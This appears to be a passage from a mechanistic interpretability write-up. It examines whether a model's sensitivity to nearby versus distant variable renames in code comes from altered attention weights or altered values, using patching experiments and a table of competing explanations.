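The nearby rename causes a loss of 3.0 and the distant one a loss of 1.0, so the proximity effect is 2.0. Restoring the original weights reduces the losses to 1.0 and 0.5, and the difference to 0.5. Altered weights would then explain 75% of the proximity effect, but only two thirds of the nearby rename's loss and half of the distant one's. The reverse substitution would again show how much of this depends on altered content.

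Combining one run's attention weights with another run's values can put the model in an unfamiliar state, so weights from an unrelated input would be a useful control. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), the model Ouro got 251 of 256 answers right when researchers steered its internal state and none without steering. Copying only the steered run's attention weights into the unsteered run gave 248 right answers, while copying weights from an unrelated problem gave none.

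### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | Renaming `n` does more harm with both comments | The more harmful rename switches with the comment |
| Nearby changes alter attention weights | Restoring the weights removes most of the near–far difference | The difference stays about the same |
| The referenced line takes in altered content from its neighbours | Restoring the values it reads from the renamed tokens removes most of the difference | The difference stays about the same |
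| Relevance to the task | No difference, because neither variable matters for the fix | A clear difference |
| Copying errors | A difference on the whole method, but not on the revised tokens | A clear difference on the revised tokens |
| Familiar patterns | A difference only when the nearby rename makes the code more unusual | An equal difference for common and unusual names |

Local attention could produce the result in the second or the third row. If heads at line 3 always give a lot of weight to line 2, a rename in line 2 can alter the vectors at line 3 without changing any attention weights. So we couldn't reject local attention just because restoring the weights had no effect.

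Restoring the attention weights could have a large effect even if attention is not local, because the altered weights might belong to retrieval heads that attend from the end of the prompt to line 3, the line the task refers to. Researchers could check this by restoring only the weights between nearby tokens, and then only those from the end of the prompt to line 3.

Researchers could also compare renames the same distance before and after the referenced line. If both did equal harm, that would count against the third row's explanation, because the causal mask prevents later changes from affecting that line's vectors.

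None of the studies described here includes this test. A search of recent work on separating attention weights from values also found no near–far comparison, but it did not specifically target studies of code revision, so one may exist.

Garg and Beck report the closest result on distance. In the first layer of their number-sequence model, restoring the original state at a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring it at an uncorrupted one, and the effect fell sharply with distance after the nearest corrupted token. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions mattered more. This shows how a change spreads from the altered token through the network, but their task had no referenced region from which to measure distance.
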